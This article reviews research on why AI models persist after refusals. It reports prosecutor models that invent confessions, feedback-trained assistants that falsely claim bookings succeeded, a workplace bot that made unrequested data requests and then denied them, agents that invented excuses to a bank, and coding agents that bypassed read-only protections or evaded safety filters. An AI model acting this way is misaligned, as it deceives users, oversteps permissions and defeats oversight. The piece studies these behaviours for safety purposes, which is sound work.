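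The same thing happened in a second experiment, on short stories. Under the reward model alone, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The benchmark score for creative writing fell from a peak of 58.9 out of 100 to 56.0, while the Dynalize run ended at 60.8. Habits also spread to the model's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of that reasoning that named the online forum behind the writing prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

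The counselling result warrants some caution. GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, so it might have favoured a policy that avoided flaws it had identified. Two other judges rated the same conversations and found late-training advantages for Dynalize of 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with GLM 5.2's 0.45. That makes a biased judge an unlikely explanation, although GLM 5.2 still played the patients. The comparison also uses one main run of each kind, and outsiders can't repeat it exactly because the dataset is private and the reward model is proprietary.

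The study did not test refusals. Its appendix describes every penalty found in the counselling runs, and none concerns a patient's reluctance or a patient who has said no. A few come near:

- "Pre-emptive reassurance about burden" covers promising that an exercise won't be a chore before the patient has agreed to try it.
- "Overly directive action prescription" covers telling the patient exactly when and how to do something, which the description calls "prescriptive or pushy".
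- "Premature follow-up after activity assignment" covers asking how an exercise went before the patient has done it.
- "Closing ritual question overkill" covers formulaic offers of more help at the end of a conversation.

The absence of a penalty for ignoring refusals is weak evidence that the policy respected them. GLM 5.2 could propose a penalty only if the flaw appeared in high-scoring replies to at least two of the 16 prompts it sampled, and patients may rarely have refused anything in those conversations. Its instructions also listed length, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical flaws, which probably steered it towards flaws of style.

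### Two repairs that did not stop it

Baldo and colleagues also ran a multi-turn version of their training, in which the reward model's input included the policy's own earlier turns. It could therefore in principle penalize repetition that scoring single replies might miss, such as a third "Okay" in a row. But the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. Some of the flaws were the same as before, including stacked questions.

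A longer conversation gives the reward model more text to score, but it doesn't change which kinds of replies the model has learned to score highly. The reward was still an average of scores for individual replies, with no separate term for whether the patient got what they wanted. If the reward model gives higher scores to replies with an extra suggestion, a policy that makes one on every turn gets a higher score each time.

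The researchers also tried correcting the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs, each pairing a high-scoring reply that had none of the known flaws with a reply that had at least one, and added them to the original training set of about 30,000 samples. They then trained a fresh policy on the new reward model. Its MindEval score again rose and then fell, and the flaws that emerged were mostly new. One was the opposite of the old excess: a curt sign-off such as "Night." that didn't acknowledge what the patient had shared.

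Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain why repairs of this kind can fail. Features that raters like tend to occur together, so when developers remove the reward for one, training can shift to another. They showed this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a penalty for every token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes. Replies became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Confidence and accuracy did not change without the length penalty, so the penalty caused the shift.

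They also prove that no test on a fixed set of replies can distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved elsewhere. The retrained counselling reward model, for example, picked the preferred reply in 78.61% of test pairs, against 78.48% for the original, and neither figure revealed the new flaws. A developer has to train a policy on the repaired reward and look at what it does. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found none that reported the evidence needed to show that the bias had gone.

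This suggests that if a penalty targets one wording of a repeated offer, the assistant might only switch to another. An assistant that loses reward for asking "Would you like insurance?" a second time could start mentioning how many passengers on the line buy it. None of these studies tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to define the penalty by what the user refused rather than by the words of the offer.

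### Tendencies that are easy to invoke and hard to suppress

Han tested how well users can switch off a model's habit of offering more by asking it to stop. He trained three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same questions with different example answers. The baseline answers were direct and proportionate. The second set avoided saying too little by adding context and related help, and the third gave only the minimum. He then asked each version to stay strictly within the request.

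Under that instruction, the version trained to avoid saying too little wrote 40 Chinese characters on average, compared with 22 for the baseline and 27 for the minimal version. When the instruction was to add no unrequested help, the gap was much smaller, 29 characters against 24, and its uncertainty range just included zero. He also gave each version the opening of an answer that was already sufficient and checked whether it stopped there. The baseline stopped at once in 62 of 100 cases, and the version trained to add more did so in 48. With a larger, seven-billion-parameter model, the counts were 49 and 3.

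Not every trained tendency persisted like this. For example, models that had learned to use emoji added none in 36 test replies where the user asked for a narrower answer. The tendencies that persisted mostly involved doing more than the user wanted, such as adding extra caveats and further help.

In the part of the study that most resembles a refusal, Han told six existing models not to suggest a next step. GPT-5.1 complied fully in 14 of 16 cases and a Claude model in 13, with partial lapses in the rest. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied fully in only 7 and lapsed partially in 9, while an older DeepSeek chat model with seven billion parameters disregarded the instruction outright in 7 of 16. An instruction given in advance differs somewhat from a refusal of an offer the assistant has already made, but a model that doesn't follow the instruction will probably also have trouble accepting the refusal.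 The GPT-5.1 and Claude results show that the tendency is not inevitable.

This evidence supports the idea that carrying on can become a persistent habit, but it doesn't show that reward models are responsible. Han installed the tendency by having the models imitate example answers, without a reward model. The answers that added more help were also longer, so some of the effect may be a learned habit of length. Follow-up training on preference pairs that favoured fuller answers strengthened the tendency, though less than further imitation did. Training on pairs that favoured minimal answers cut the stubborn version's replies from 40 characters to 13 when Han asked it to stay within the request. These results suggest that preference training can teach a model either to continue or to stop, but the follow-up tests used only 12 examples for each instruction.

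### Why preference training might favour yielding

If raters like agreement, preference training should instead make an assistant quick to accept a no, and there is evidence consistent with this. In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured whether models give more weight to the user's statements or their own. In the test conversations, the user and the assistant assigned different colours to the same object, or different numbers to the same letter, and the model then had to state the colour or number. The researchers balanced who spoke first, and the assignments were arbitrary, so the model couldn't answer from knowledge of the world. GPT-4o sided with the user on 93% of the colour questions and 73% of the number questions.

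They then looked for the cause by further training two open-weight models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy from preference pairs without a separate reward model. On two widely used preference datasets, DPO made both models favour the user more. Training on examples of step-by-step reasoning made them favour the user less. The researchers attribute the first effect to human preferences, although the preferences in one of the two datasets, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4-class language models.

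This leaning may be weaker in newer assistants, which learn from a lot of reasoning as well as from preferences. Claude Sonnet 4 was close to neutral. GPT-5 was less consistent, agreeing with the user on 85% of the colour questions but only 41% of the number questions. Users still influence recent models in other ways. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) found that every model tested judged a social situation less well when the user's description was slanted. In one case, the user treated a new colleague's politeness as suspicious, and the model called it "a classic ingratiation tactic". Shapira and colleagues' study of sycophancy similarly found that the reward models they tested scored agreement above correction on a substantial minority of questions.

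An assistant can often accept a refusal and renew the offer in the same reply, so these findings need not contradict the case for carrying on. For example, it can write "Of course, no insurance" and add that cover is available until departure. A reward model that rewards both agreeing with the user and offering more could score this reply above a plain acceptance. In the halt experiment described by Munirathinam, GPT-4o agents did something similar when they carried on with the task and then acknowledged the operator's message in their summaries.

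The colour test measures which of two contradictory statements a model accepts as true. This is relevant when persisting would mean disputing what the user has said, for instance by insisting that they do need insurance. In such cases, preference training probably favours yielding. The test is much less relevant to a further offer that doesn't contradict the user. Most models in the test also tended to accept whichever statement came last, so a refusal might lose influence as the conversation moves on.

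On balance, preference training seems more likely to produce assistants that accept a refusal and then offer again than assistants that argue. The evidence for amplification is strong, but it comes from agreement and verbal habits, so extending it to refusals is an inference. The method Shapira and colleagues used for agreement could test this inference with little effort. Researchers could take conversations in which a user has just declined something, write 64 replies that accept the refusal and 64 that accept it and then renew the offer, and score them all with public reward models. The replies should be matched for length, because renewing the offer adds words and length alone can raise a score. Scoring the same offers in conversations without a refusal would then show how much a refusal lowers their scores.

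## Rewards that depend on the other party saying yes

An outcome reward for selling insurance does not depend on how many times the assistant asked. Suppose a developer gives the booking assistant a reward of 1 for each policy sold and 0 otherwise, and that one in eight customers who have said "no thanks" agrees when asked again. The assistant then gets no reward for accepting the refusal and an average of 0.125 for asking again, with nothing subtracted for annoying the other seven customers.

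Training picks up this difference by comparing rollouts. Suppose that in 16 rollouts of the same conversation, eight stop at the refusal, eight ask again, and one of those that ask again makes the sale. The average reward is about 0.06, so the sale scores 0.94 above average and the other 15 rollouts score 0.06 below it. The eight that asked again have an average advantage of +0.06, and the eight that stopped have −0.06. The update therefore favours asking again, even though it failed seven times out of eight.

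Under such a reward, a refusal makes the reward harder to reach but gives the assistant no information about what it ought to do. If no customer ever gave way, all 16 rollouts would score 0 and the update would neither strengthen nor weaken persistence, so a pushy habit from earlier training would survive. A reward can teach an assistant to stop only if it penalizes continuing or gives points for stopping.

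### A prosecutor before a doubtful juror

The prosecutor experiment by Wei and colleagues shows what a model can learn when it is rewarded for raising a juror's belief over three speeches. The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published proceedings run from 1674 to 1913. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had split the trial records into separate items of evidence in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. Each case therefore has a fixed list of evidence, and a judge model can count the specific facts a prosecutor asserts that are not on it.

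Wei and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing. A larger Qwen model played the juror. The neutral juror began with a belief in guilt of 0.5, while the stubborn one began at 0.1 and was told to update reluctantly and demand decisive, corroborated evidence. Training ran for 100 steps of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method that compares rollouts as described above.

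Qwen3-4B raised the stubborn juror's belief in guilt by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after. Qwen3-8B raised it by 0.37 before and 0.86 after. Since the juror started at 0.1, both trained prosecutors brought its belief to about 0.96. Their fabricated claims also rose from about one per game to more than six. After training, 73% of Qwen3-4B's games with the neutral juror contained false information, as did nearly all of its games with the stubborn one.

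That last comparison comes closest to showing that reluctance leads to worse conduct, but the jurors differ in two ways. A prosecutor can gain more reward from the stubborn juror, at most 0.9 compared with 0.5, and that juror also asks for specific, well-supported proof. When the case file lacks such proof, a prosecutor can meet the demand only by making something up.

In one test case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained Qwen3-4B prosecutor opened with mostly real evidence, including the discovery of the clothes under a bed. The juror put guilt at 0.45, chose to acquit, and noted that nobody had seen the theft or confessed to it. The prosecutor listed those gaps in its private reasoning. In its second speech, it invented a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a public house, although the trial took place no later than 1913, before surveillance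 video existed.

An acquittal with stated reasons is close to a refusal with a stated condition. Returning with a real confession would have been legitimate, but the case file contained none.

The Qwen3-8B prosecutor also made up evidence when the juror was almost convinced. In a forgery case, the juror's belief was already at 0.92 before the third speech, and the prosecutor still invented a forensic examiner, bank records and a recorded confession. A reward for belief keeps increasing until belief reaches 1, so a model can still gain by pressing someone who mostly agrees.

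The experiment can't show whether training leads to more attempts, because the prosecutor always speaks three times. Training could only increase how far each attempt went. The juror was also told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so an invented confession worked about as well as a real one. A human juror might have asked to see the note. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how well lying works in a courtroom, but it is more realistic for a customer who can't check what an assistant says about a policy.

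The reward led the prosecutor to fabricate claims even though its prompt asked it to be honest about what it presented. After training, the same models also made substantially more fabricated claims in settings they had not been trained on, when they played a seller inviting a buyer to view a house or a nutritionist advising a patient. The count for Qwen3-8B more than doubled.

The same model played the juror and labeled misconduct in the speeches, so its labels needed an outside check. Human annotators reviewed 30 transcripts and agreed with 95% of its labels on the 11 strategies that the researchers treated as misaligned. The transcripts came from models before training and models trained with a penalty, so they did not include the prosecutors that fabricated the most.

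### Which arguments paid

Wei and colleagues next asked which kinds of argument were associated with a larger change in belief. They classified persuasion into 42 strategies, 31 acceptable and 11 misaligned, and analysed 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror. Some cases are easier to win and some prompts produce better speeches, so they removed the average effect of each case and of each combination of prompt and model. They then correlated the remaining variation in each strategy's use with the remaining variation in the juror's final belief.

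Three misaligned strategies were among those most strongly correlated with higher juror belief: inventing evidence, distorting real evidence, and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach. Training had increased the use of these three the most. Honest strategies also correlated with higher belief, including logical argument and anchoring, which sets an early reference point for later judgements.

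These are correlations, and a speech that invents a witness may also argue well. They still count against the idea that the prosecutor had to lie to earn its reward. Wei and colleagues suggest that training drifts towards whichever rewarding behaviour is easiest to find. An invented confession is easier to find because it fits almost any case, while a good logical argument depends on the evidence.

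The list of acceptable strategies includes time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and "door-in-the-face", in which the persuader makes a large request, ordinarily expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. A prosecutor or salesman could therefore wear someone down using only acceptable strategies, without adding to the count of misaligned ones.

Fabrication need not be deliberate lying. The researchers collected invented claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked models from each stage whether the claims were true. Claims from late in training were easier to recognise as false, but for any given set of claims, the more heavily trained models recognised fewer. All the models did worse when asked mid-trial, while still acting as the prosecutor, than when asked the question on its own. So an assistant trained this way might repeat a false reason for buying insurance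 without recognising it as false. Teaching the prosecutors to spot fabrications did little to stop fabrication, whereas penalising misaligned strategies reduced their use.

### Assistants trained on users' ratings

Rewards for agreement can also come from the thumbs-up button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it on the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, and used the updated model in the next round. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a good or bad label for each reply, which a thumbs-up button supplies.

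One of the four settings includes a refusal by a tool. A user asks for a restaurant table, a flight or an event ticket, and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. The error message also tells the assistant not to give false information. In one example, the model before training mentioned a technical problem and said it would try again. Simulated users tended to rate replies that admitted an error poorly, and training taught the model three ways around it:

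- It announced that the booking had succeeded.
- It cast doubt on whether the user should book at all.
- It carried on as though it had never tried, for instance by asking for more details.

In the first and third, the assistant acts as if the tool had not refused, which is the most serious form of persistence. In the second, it gives up on the booking but hides why. Each time, the assistant avoids reporting the failure, and the user learns that there is no table only after giving the rating.

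Results from the therapy and advice settings suggest that a reward for approval teaches a model to yield when the user already leans towards the rewarded answer, and to push when the user has to be persuaded. In the therapy setting, users wanted support for something harmful, such as returning to a drug, and rated the model highly when it gave that support, so it learned to agree with them. In the advice setting, users were undecided about a risky choice, and the simulation gave those who took the risk a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and more users took the risk.

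The model could also learn which users to exploit. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, and notes on each user's character hinted at which ones. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. Training barely changed its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The same could happen with repeated offers. In the insurance example, all the reward for asking again comes from the one customer in eight who gives in. A policy that could recognise such customers would get nearly as much reward by pressing only them, and its average number of repeated offers would look modest. Williams and colleagues did not test repeated offers, but their result is a reason to report persistence separately for different kinds of users.

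Screening the training data changed the behaviour but did not reliably remove it. When a second model discarded conversations it judged harmful, the booking assistant learned to talk users out of bookings instead of learning to lie about them. Mixing in ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did not help much in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data.

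The harmful behaviours appeared within a few training rounds, but the conversations had only one or two assistant replies. Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps. This was unstable and did not noticeably increase harm, so the study offers little evidence about pestering over a long exchange. They also had to choose how their users gave ratings. They argue that this choice matters less than it seems, because a small minority of users who rate this way could be enough to produce the harmful behaviours.

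### When the other party holds out

Whether asking again works depends heavily on who is being asked. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, using a begging game between language models. A "holder" has won $100 and has instructions to keep as much as possible. A "requester" raises money for a cause and may appeal to emotion or reason, but may not threaten or deceive. Each side gets up to ten turns. Fifteen agents played each other in both roles, for 1,049 games.

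Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in how much was given, while which agent asked for it explained 2%. The gap was partly due to extreme holders. Some gave away almost nothing, and two that the researchers had trained gave away a great deal. Without those agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Changing the appeal from one named person to a group in crisis changed what requesters wrote but did not meaningfully change the amounts given.

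Holders that refused the first request more often tended to lose less money overall. First-turn refusal rates ranged from 27% to 100%, and every holder that refused at least three quarters of opening requests gave away less than 13% of its money. This pattern held when the researchers measured refusals in one half of the games and losses in the other. Small concessions also limited losses. Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely refused the first request, but it conceded small amounts and gave away 11% of its money.

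The first request got nothing in roughly 650 games. Holders never gave anything in 492 of them and made their first concession after the opening turn in the other 159. The requester therefore eventually got some money in about a quarter of these games, taking 42% of the endowment on average. This makes continuing after an unsuccessful opening worth about $10 per game, though that average covers very different holders, some of which never gave in at all. The estimate is also slightly too low, because 35 of the unsuccessful openings came from games that ended at once when the requester's software failed.

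A developer who rewarded requesters for the money they raised would therefore be rewarding them for continuing after a refusal. Sadab and colleagues did not train requesters with such a reward, so we can only infer what the requesters would learn.

They trained Qwen3-8B by imitation on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant always did the persuading and almost never declined a request. When the model then played the holder, the role being persuaded to give money away, it gave away 83.5% of its money, up from 12.4% before the training. Its average concession on the first turn rose from $4.71 to $29.78.

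Retraining made the model much less ready to refuse, but it seems to have made it only slightly better as a requester. The retrained model raised 19.8% of the endowment, while the original raised about 18% in the games where its software worked. The original's overall figure was 9.1% because its software failed in half its games as requester, and those games counted as zeros.

It isn't clear why. The lack of refusals in the dialogues is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not train a comparison model on persuasive dialogues with refusals. The two versions of the model also ran on different software, which could have contributed. The model learned by copying examples, so the result doesn't show that a reward for persuasion would have the same effect.

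Imitation could also teach refusal. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 842 turns from two holders that had never lost a game. Its losses fell from 94.8% of the endowment to 1.0%. They also trained a requester on successful appeals, and then matched the old and new versions against each other:

| | Original holder | Holder trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Original requester | 90.6% taken | 0.0% taken |
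| Requester trained on successful appeals | 99.0% taken | 2.1% taken |

Neither holder would be a good training partner for studying persistence. The original gave away everything in 92% of its games, which lasted 2.4 turns on average, so a requester would seldom meet a lasting refusal. The retrained holder almost never gave way, so nearly all attempts would earn the same reward of zero. A partner that refuses at first and gives in later would probably teach persistence most strongly. Assistant-like simulated users may well behave that way, which makes them risky for training as well as for testing.

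### What simulated listeners can show about people

People vary in how much an argument moves them, and the simulated juror covers only part of that variation. Its prompt told it to update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that large language models come fairly close to that rule without instructions, whereas experiments with people show systematic departures from it. One model of those departures, from the economist David Grether, can be written in terms of odds:

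$$\text{new odds} = (\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta} \times (\text{old odds})^{\alpha}$$

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. A $\beta$ below 1 describes someone who reacts too little to evidence.

Suppose a juror starts with a 10% belief in guilt, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears evidence that is 81 times more likely if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. A Bayesian juror moves to odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, while a juror with $\beta = 0.5$ moves only to even odds, or 50%. If the prosecutor is rewarded for the juror's belief in guilt, the same honest case leaves at most 0.1 to gain from the Bayesian juror and 0.5 from the other, so the prosecutor has much more reason to keep trying to persuade the second juror.

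Cheng and colleagues showed that what a persuader learns depends on the decision-maker it trains against. Small models trained against several kinds of decision-maker changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian ones, even when the decision-maker in the test was GPT-5-mini. A persuader trained against only one kind may therefore be a poor guide to what training against real people would produce.

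Grether's formula also has no term for irritation. Repeating a plea adds no evidence, so with $\alpha$ at 1 the listener's belief doesn't change. A person might instead trust the speaker less or walk away, as the rule-based smoking clients did after too many premature requests. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a simulation in which belief can fall as well as rise. Its training method rewards the persuader according to the listener's belief during the conversation as well as at the end. The trained persuaders learned to find out what the listener thought before making their case, and did better than persuaders rewarded only for the outcome. This advantage held with listener models not used in training, but has not yet been shown with people.

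In simulations like these, researchers control both the reward and the listener and can compare the policy before and after training, so they can show that a particular combination produces lying or pressure. The simulations don't measure how often people would reward the same behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran no trials with real users, which they considered costly and ethically difficult in settings such as drug relapse. They instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with human evaluators in less dangerous tasks.

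Testing a travel-insurance offer would be much easier. A developer would need to know how many real customers buy after a second request, and how many abandon the booking or don't come back. The juror and the holder are rough proxies for the first number but not the second, because neither could end the conversation.

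## Causes other than the reward

Wei and colleagues and Williams and colleagues chose the rewards for the models they studied, but outsiders see only the behavior of an assistant already on the market, and a reward is one of several possible causes of that behavior. Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp* reports that a courier in India asked a customer to stop an AI assistant that was phoning him every minute. The courier would have heard the same calls whether the model had learned to keep ringing, a programmer had set a redial timer, or the customer had told the assistant not to give up.

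### A timer behind the conversation

Grok Bot is a workplace assistant from xAI that users connect to their email, calendar and other applications. NewCore's press release *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026) describes how two of these bots, on employees' accounts, made 31 requests over five days for data that nobody had asked them to fetch. None of the requests reached any data. NewCore sells a gateway that holds an agent's requests until the owner approves them by phone, and drops any not approved within three minutes. The company therefore had a complete log and a commercial reason to publicise it.

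NewCore noticed the requests on one account and set up the second bot to see whether they would recur. One afternoon the second bot's owner gave it real work and turned down four offers to automate such work. SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d'un salarié* lists the offers: a morning summary, an evening count of code changes, repeats of other analyses, and accepting meeting invitations. The bot replied, "I won't set that up, and I'll stop offering recurring check-ins," according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*.

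The conversation ended at 16:14. According to the timeline in Buzzarena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation*, the bot asked for the owner's calendar at 7:46 the next day and made twelve requests that morning, including some for Gmail, Slack and GitHub.

xAI's support team attributed the requests to a built-in feature called proactive check-ins, in which the company's servers wake the bot to look for useful work. This could explain why the assistant appeared to agree to stop and then continued. Users and administrators could not turn the feature off until xAI added a setting on 12 November, after NewCore complained. The feature is still on by default.

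The timing supports xAI's explanation. Both bots first asked for a calendar about four hours after setup, then asked again about an hour later and the next morning. Only one of the two owners is known to have turned down the four offers, and his bot had begun its unprompted requests before that afternoon. The requests the next morning covered more applications than the early ones, but the owner had spent the afternoon using the bot with several of those applications, which may be why it tried them.

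The role of training depends on whether the model could see the afternoon's conversation when the server woke it. If it couldn't, training could not have made it respect the four refusals. If it could and opened Gmail anyway, its training is relevant, and the timer explains only why it had the opportunity. Attributing the requests to a feature doesn't show whether the model could see the conversation.

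The bot also denied making any requests and said it had been idle overnight. According to SocialMag, NewCore said the background activity was probably missing from the history the bot could consult. The denial was false, but it is poor evidence that the bot meant to deceive.

Accounts also differ on what the owner refused. NewCore says he declined offers of recurring check-ins. UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says he told the bot four times not to act independently. Forbidding independent action rules out background reading he may not know about, which declining a check-in such as a morning summary does not clearly do. NewCore ran the test, so its narrower version is safer to rely on.

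The four offers are more likely than the background requests to reflect a trained habit. Each was for a different routine, so the second was not strictly a repeat of the first, but the owner's wishes were clear by the fourth. Shapira and colleagues showed by calculation that reward models can amplify a slight preference for extra offers. Product design could also explain the offers, since xAI's documentation presents Grok Bot as an assistant that finds work to propose, and the bot's hidden instructions may tell it to do so.

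### A user who said to keep trying

Persistence can also be what the user asked for. Matilda Glynn-Henley, an independent AI safety researcher, tested such a case in a simulation that the evaluation company Vals AI published. A fictional customer had paid £350 for a train from London to Glasgow, which the operator cancelled. She asked an AI assistant to get her a refund a week after the 28-day claim period had ended. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* prints the customer's instructions, which included "keep trying anything you think of to get it". She also said she would do nothing herself.

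Six models attempted the task with access to email and the web. The researchers intercepted everything the models sent, and another language model wrote the replies. None of the six got the money back. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including 50 to the office of one member of parliament. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 8 messages in 12 simulated weeks.

Some persistence after a refusal is legitimate because the user asked for it. A user may tell an assistant to keep trying after a railway company says no, and the company's refusal does not rule out a first letter to the regulator. GPT-6 Astra mostly kept to options that were still open, by asking the regulator for guidance and writing to free university legal clinics.

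Dealing with the bank was harder. All six agents asked it to reverse the payment, but it refused to do so until the customer proved her identity. She was unavailable, so the agents couldn't meet that condition, yet they sent the bank 152 messages between them. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why she couldn't complete the check, first that she was abroad and later that she was somewhere remote with poor phone reception. Her instructions explain why it kept writing, but it could have done so without lying.

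Every agent received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why Grok averaged more than twelve messages a day and Opus fewer than one a week. Differences in training might explain it, but so might chance, because each model ran only once. The conditions were also unequal. *研究人员让 6 款 AI 智能体尝试"追回火车票退款"，暴露模型使用激进方式执行任务风险*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that each agent could use up to 40 million tokens and that Grok had used all of its tokens after 15 days. Nobody knows whether Grok would have sent messages less often after that.

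The Russian account *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* adds two caveats from the researchers. The simulated recipients answered quickly, which gave the agents more chances to write back. The harness, the software that runs an agent and feeds it messages, also automatically prompted agents to continue when they finished a stretch of work.

That second caveat matters a good deal for measuring persistence, because an agent that decides to stop and then receives a prompt to go on has a new instruction. Its next email is weak evidence of whether it would have stopped on its own. TechRadar calls Muse Spark 1.3 the most persistent of the six because it alone sent emails in all twelve weeks. It sent 69 messages, far fewer than Grok, and 54 of them went to the bank. It may have kept going partly because of how often the harness restarted it. Grok could not have lasted twelve weeks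 on its budget.

The low count for Opus is a little more informative. If Opus received similar prompts to continue, it mostly sent nothing further. That would show that a strong instruction doesn't force a model to keep sending messages, though we can't tell from a single run how reliably Opus stops.

### An error that might not be a refusal

In both cases so far, somebody refused in words. Tools often return an error instead, and an agent has to work out whether the error is a fault it should fix or a restriction it should obey. Lim and Neo (2026) tested how much that ambiguity matters in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*.

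One experiment used 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, each cut off partway through. The model under test continued each session as the coding agent for up to three exchanges, while a second language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote the user's messages and the tools' replies. In one scenario, the agent's task required changing a particular file, but its attempt returned an error saying the file was read-only. A judge model then assessed whether the agent had tried to bypass the protection.

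Each of the three models tested did so in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. But a file can be read-only by accident, and a user who has just asked for a change to it might want the agent to fix the setting. So Lim and Neo reran the same 100 sessions with an explicit project rule against agents editing read-only files or changing their permissions.

| Model | Violations in 100 sessions, no explicit rule | Violations in 100 sessions, explicit rule |
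|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87 to 94 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87 to 94 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 87 to 94 | 13 |

The models were the same in both rounds, so training can't explain the drop. An observer who saw only the first round might well have concluded that all three had learned to push past any barrier. The result agrees with the search experiment, where the wording of a refusal changed how often agents accepted it.

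Still, the rule both made clear that the protection was deliberate and added a direct prohibition. Testing an error message that explained why the file was locked, without forbidding anything, would show how much of the drop came from the explanation alone. Training may also be why the models treated a bare error as something to fix. The experiment shows that a clear rule can override that default, but not where the default came from.

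Kimi K3's 13 violations are harder to attribute to ambiguity. In one session it wrote in its reasoning, "I'm told not to modify it, I need to work around it." In another, it made a forbidden attempt, reread the rule and then left the file alone, which looks more like a lapse than defiance. The 13 cases seem to be a mixture of the two. With 100 sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, and the other two models, which had no violations, could have true rates of up to about 4%.

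Another of Lim and Neo's scenarios gives a baseline without any refusal. The user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 of 100 sessions, compared with 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.6 Terra, although some of the edits changed only comments or documentation. Kimi K3's violations of the file rule may therefore come from a general tendency to do more than the user asked rather than from anything it learned about refusals.

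Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, has also reported this tendency, which it calls "excessive proactiveness", and suspects that training on long tasks caused it. That training might involve an outcome reward, since an agent has to get past many obstacles to finish a long task. Moonshot offers this explanation as speculation, and Lim and Neo did not compare versions of Kimi K3 with and without that training.

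The model that wrote and judged the audit's sessions comes from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it might have treated that model differently. A human reviewer agreed with its file-permission verdicts in all eight cases the reviewer could decide. This is reassuring, but the sample is small.

### Too few refusals to learn from

A model might also persist after a refusal because its training data contains few examples of stopping for it to imitate. Few of the conversations and task records may include a refusal, and fewer still may show an assistant accepting one. Testing this hypothesis would require counting the refusals in training data, then changing that number while keeping the rewards the same.

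The effects of reward are easy to confuse with those of unfamiliarity with refusals, because the same training can produce both. Search-R1 earned no reward in training for answering "unknown", and if it trained with an ordinary search tool, it had also never received a refusal. Either could explain why it didn't give up.

In the search experiment, the two Qwen3 models almost always accepted an explained refusal, even though nobody had told them to expect one. This suggests that unfamiliarity does not fully explain persistence, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the models may have seen similar messages from other tools during training.

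Agents can also persist after a safety filter blocks an action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. In one of those studies, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carried out transactions for customers. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to do them.

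An agent with little experience of deliberate blocks might treat each one as an ordinary error and try something else. An agent trained to finish tasks by any route would do the same. Dantas and colleagues caution that the finding rests on a single study that nobody has replicated.

Test conversations can also be unfamiliar because researchers often write or borrow the earlier turns. In Lim and Neo's audit, every session began with work by a Claude model, and none of the three models tested was a Claude model. A model may behave differently when it continues another model's work, but the audit did not measure this. If the earlier turns show the assistant ignoring two refusals, the model being tested may simply continue the pattern.

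### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts that a different change will reduce the number of attempts after a refusal:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Product design | Switch off automatic wake-ups and follow-up prompts | Attempts stop, with the same model and the same conversation |
| Instructions | Replace "keep trying anything" with "ask once and tell me the answer" | Attempts fall sharply |
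| Ambiguity | Have the tool explain that the block is deliberate | Attempts fall without any added prohibition |
| Unfamiliarity | Train on examples of accepted refusals, with the rewards unchanged | Attempts fall, including for kinds of refusal not in the examples |
| Reward training | Train two copies of one model with different rewards | The copies differ when everything else is the same |

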